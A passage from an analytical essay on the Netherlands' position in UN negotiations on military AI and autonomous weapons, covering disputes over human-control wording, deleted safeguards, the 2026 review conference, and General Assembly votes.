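The final text changed the wording of the Dutch standard. It refers to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer qualifies "control". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a system's operation. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces also rely on controls other than direct human ones. Canada preferred the original order but was willing to compromise, while Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words. The practical difference may be small, since Italy's delegate said afterwards that the text recognises human judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

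Other deletions probably matter more. The Washington Post reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had pushed to remove several safeguards on the last day of the talks. Tan (2026), who summarised the report for China's state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, writes that the newspaper relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. The deleted passages required systems to be "predictable" and "reliable", users to consider ethics, and humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the revisions came in the final 15 hours.

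The sources are anonymous, but public statements support part of their account. A week after the session, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The dispute over predictability also began before the final day. In January, Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of a passage from an earlier draft that required the effects of these weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

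These were substantial losses for the Netherlands. Its submission lists unpredictable behaviour as one way AI could lead a state to break the law, and much of TEVV is meant to check predictability and reliability. Human review of targets would have helped set a definite minimum for "context-appropriate" control. In den Bosch said, however, that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement should still oblige a state to do some testing, though claiming to understand a system is easier than showing that it is reliable.

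### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group left its next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most participating states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. During the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then a reference to "binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and those terms were also removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

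Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for the lack of formal negotiations, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia. The Associated Press summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. This overstates the result, because the states left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. They can still agree on a protocol, but either Russia or the United States can block it. In the meantime, each government decides how much human control its autonomous weapons need under existing law, much as Russia had wanted.

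## What kind of international rules the Netherlands wants

The talks on autonomous weapons had produced a draft text, but in 2025 governments had none for the rest of military AI, including decision support systems, and the Dutch government did not propose one. It instead describes the qualities it wants in international governance. The heading lists these as "flexible, inclusive and realistic", while the paragraph below it says "flexible, balanced and realistic". The inconsistency hardly matters, because the government wants many parties to take part and the result to weigh benefits against risks.

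### The Dutch position in four parts

Flexibility means that rules should keep up with changes in technology and on the battlefield. A rule written in 2020 for image-recognition software might have missed the language models that entered targeting systems four years later, while a rule for any software that proposes a target would have covered both. Some treaties are flexible too, and the Dutch government does not claim that only voluntary rules can be. New Zealand points out in its reply to the Secretary-General that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons already forbid states from using AI to develop such weapons. Those conventions define the weapons by their purpose, so they also cover biological and chemical agents that nobody has invented yet.

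The government also wants states, research institutes, civil society and industry to develop a shared understanding of military AI, its opportunities and risks, and possible solutions. Private companies drive much of the innovation, so diplomats would struggle to write sensible rules without the companies' engineers. But firms that sell targeting software have an interest in weak rules for it. The Dutch proposal partly allows for this, since it includes companies in the dialogue but does not ask for them to have a vote.

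States should then establish safeguards, for example to ensure "traceability or understandability". A system is traceable if people can reconstruct what data it used, what it recommended and who approved the result. It is understandable if its users can make sense of the result when they get it. In a case like the Minab strike, a traceable system would let investigators find the outdated record quickly. An understandable one might have shown officers the record's age before they approved the attack. The government does not propose outside checks on a state's safeguards.

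Finally, the Netherlands wants governance to take account of states' different views on regulation. Negotiators can hardly avoid this, since no state has to join a treaty. But making it a principle favours the governments that want the fewest rules, because a text that every state can accept will rarely be stricter than those governments like.

The government adds that, within existing legal obligations, governance "should not hamper states' abilities to innovate". This probably means only that rules should not burden useful research without good reason, but taken literally it would exclude almost any new prohibition. If governments wanted to ban software that selects people as targets from their phone contacts, for example, a state developing such software could correctly object that the ban hampers innovation. In *UNGA 1C80* (2025), the Kingdom of the Netherlands' speech to the First Committee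 that autumn, Ambassador In den Bosch said that his country seeks international cooperation to strengthen and build on existing law where current rules fall short, an exception that the sentence in the submission does not make.

### What the Dutch government leaves out

The government neither proposes a treaty nor rules one out. It calls continued international dialogue essential but does not name a UN body to host it. This may be partly because the Global Commission had not yet published its recommendations.

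It is more surprising that the Netherlands doesn't mention aid to developing countries, because it co-wrote resolution 79/239, which addresses such aid. South Korea, Chile and Indonesia all ask for it in their replies. Without it, rich countries could do most of the talking even in a dialogue open to everyone. A small foreign ministry can send a diplomat to Geneva, but she will find it hard to judge a proposal on testing standards if nobody in her country's armed forces has ever tested a military AI system. The Secretary-General encouraged states to consider capacity-building so that all of them could take part meaningfully.

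China has emphasized this issue more. On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the General Assembly adopted for the fourth time a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. Wan and Cao (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who said the resolution reflects the legitimate demands of developing countries. He also attacked the misuse of export controls, which China has its own reasons to oppose. Still, the Chinese position offers more than the Dutch submission to a government that wants access to technology.

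### South Korea, Russia and El Salvador

South Korea is more openly cautious about binding rules than the Netherlands. In its reply, reprinted in UN General Assembly document A/80/78, South Korea says it is premature to establish "legally binding instruments or norms" before states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. It also warns that overly restrictive discussions may stifle innovation, and wants talks in the First Committee and the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that drafts recommendations, to complement REAIM, the US-led Political Declaration and the expert group on autonomous weapons. The Dutch could agree with nearly all of this, but they do not call a treaty premature, so supporting one later would be less awkward for them.

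Russia sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions or updating existing law. It also considers voluntary norms of "responsible" use premature and calls the concept Western. It would keep the subject in the expert group and the Disarmament Commission and opposes additional forums. It wants to keep terms such as context-appropriate human control and traceability, both of which the Netherlands favours, out of the discussion.

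The practical differences may be smaller than this suggests. Russia's list of ways to control AI-based weapons includes limits on targets, time and area, tests in realistic conditions, and the ability to deactivate a system. Dutch and Russian officers could probably agree on much of that list as good practice, but their governments would be much less likely to agree on a rule that other states could hold them to.

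El Salvador ultimately wants legally binding instruments. It says technology is moving faster than international law, so it would start with standards of responsible behaviour and build legal commitments on them. It also wants states to regulate or prohibit certain functions according to their risk, especially those that limit significant human control over the use of force. In the short term, El Salvador and the Netherlands could therefore support the same meetings and voluntary standards, though El Salvador has the advantage of having said what these should lead to.

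States that prefer a treaty do not always want strict rules. Iran also prefers legally binding arrangements, but considers it premature to say that existing international law, including humanitarian law, applies fully to AI. Under Iran's view, an army could face fewer legal limits during treaty negotiations than under the Dutch position.

### Dutch wording in the Secretary-General's summary

Some of the wording of the Dutch submission reappears in the summary at the front of the Secretary-General's report. According to the summary, states called for a "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental" approach and stressed the importance of avoiding restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation. Its list of principles includes understandability and traceability. The summary also includes the view that talks on autonomous weapons and on military AI are complementary.

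The summary does not attribute these views to particular governments, and the Dutch were not alone in holding them. South Korea also called the various forums complementary and wanted governance to be flexible, balanced and realistic. More than sixty states had already accepted those three adjectives in the Seoul Blueprint. South Korea and Israel both asked for an "incremental" approach, a word the Dutch did not use. The overlap is good evidence that the Dutch position was common, but it can't show that the Dutch submission influenced the summary.

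### Three days of talks

The Secretary-General ended his report with a recommendation that went further than the Dutch submission. He asked states to take concrete steps in the Assembly's next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Several states had suggested an open-ended working group, a UN body in which every member state can take part. Others thought a new UN process was inappropriate at that stage.

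The Netherlands and South Korea proposed three days of informal exchanges. In den Bosch described them as a shared baseline for advancing the agenda over the coming years. In a second speech in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* (2025) series, Kim van der Sluis, another Dutch diplomat, said the meeting should be open to all stakeholders so that their expertise would continue to guide the work. When the First Committee voted on 6 November, the Dutch delegate defended a "gradual step by step approach" that respected countries' different paces. The delegate added that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

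The Assembly adopted the proposal on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58. According to UNODA, the resolution asked for a written factual summary as well as the meeting. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $77,600 and planned two three-hour sessions a day, for a total of 18 hours. If all 193 member states had spoken for five minutes each, they would have used 16 of those hours, leaving governments little time to reconcile their positions after hearing them.

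The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Israel and the United States had voted for the 2024 resolution.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American change to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. The US delegate told the committee that the administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. The delegate called the resolution a possible first step towards a global governance regime that would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. This is a far-fetched description of a resolution that arranged a meeting and a summary, though it makes more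 sense as a worry about where such meetings might lead. The Dutch assurance that the endpoint was still open evidently did not remove that worry. The United States remained willing to discuss the subject outside the UN.

Some governments that voted in favour also had objections. Mexico complained that the sponsors had decided in advance what "responsible" means and had resisted clear references to significant human control. Egypt, a member of the core group behind the resolution, wanted firmer language on human control and did not want opportunities treated as equal to risks. India abstained on the paragraph that affirms the application of international law, because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. According to UN Transcripts, the committee vote on that paragraph was 144 in favour and 1 against, with 12 abstentions. The basic Dutch position on international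 law is therefore somewhat more contested than the vote on the whole resolution suggests.

### From A Coruña to the third resolution

Support for the REAIM summits, meanwhile, fell. Roughly two thirds of participating states signed the outcome in Seoul, but only 35 of some 80 did so at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. The high UN vote therefore does not show that states had moved closer on substance, since the UN resolutions still called on them to do less.

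The UN exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. This was a serious absence because experts discussed the Maven system, and the government with the most experience of it was not there to answer questions.

Proposals for further action ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that participants reached no consensus on them and that Russia's representative adamantly opposed anything binding. Most participants agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next.

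Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad*, think the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum that brings the scattered discussions together. They also expect difficulties, because there are so many separate initiatives and the great powers are reluctant to make norms jointly.

The great powers seem more willing to pay for research and discussion. The UN institute UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all funded it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute planned to open a forum on military AI there on 22 October, for governments, companies, researchers and others, and was also working on voluntary guidelines for industry. The forum is close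 to the inclusive dialogue the Dutch had asked for, although Geiss was vague about what it would do.

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands with 171 votes in favour, six more than in 2024. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The name suggests a format more organised than an informal exchange and closer to what the Secretary-General had recommended, but a dialogue can have a chair, a timetable and a list of topics without authority to draft rules. Whether participants get that authority matters more than whether diplomats call the result a dialogue or a process.

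### The case for and against going slowly

The best argument for the Dutch approach is that stricter texts lose the support of the states that matter most. On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, the Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command systems that include AI. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five recognised nuclear powers, voted against it. Neither France nor the United Kingdom had opposed the Dutch and Korean text. Nuclear weapons are an unusually sensitive subject, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a more demanding resolution on military AI might lose the support of such states.

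Supporters of a treaty can reply that rules may be worth having even if some major powers do not join. The convention against anti-personnel mines has many parties, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it. But the United Nations mentions reports that several countries intend to leave it. A government that feels threatened may well leave a treaty on military AI too, especially if its likely opponent has not signed.

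The American vote weakens the Dutch case. The Netherlands had avoided a treaty, a deadline and a fixed goal, and the United States still voted against the resolution and stayed away from the talks. A slow approach also gives armies time to buy systems, train officers on them and get used to their speed while diplomats are still comparing views. Rules that would have been easy to accept earlier may then require a government to give up something it relies on.

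In den Bosch gave a good argument against waiting in the speech where he proposed the three-day exchange. He complained that the Conference on Disarmament had negotiated no new agreements in thirty years, and said states should stop trying to "address all issues before starting to negotiate". The Dutch plan for military AI carries some of the same risk, because it seeks a shared understanding first and leaves governments to decide later where it should lead.

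The Netherlands was probably right to begin with talks that most states would attend, because Russia and the United States would have firmly opposed a demand for immediate treaty negotiations. It was less clearly right to leave open what the talks should lead to. It could have asked the Assembly to set a date for deciding whether to negotiate rules, and on which uses of AI, without committing any state to a treaty. That might have lost some votes, but 167 states voted in favour, so the resolution could have passed with quite a few less.
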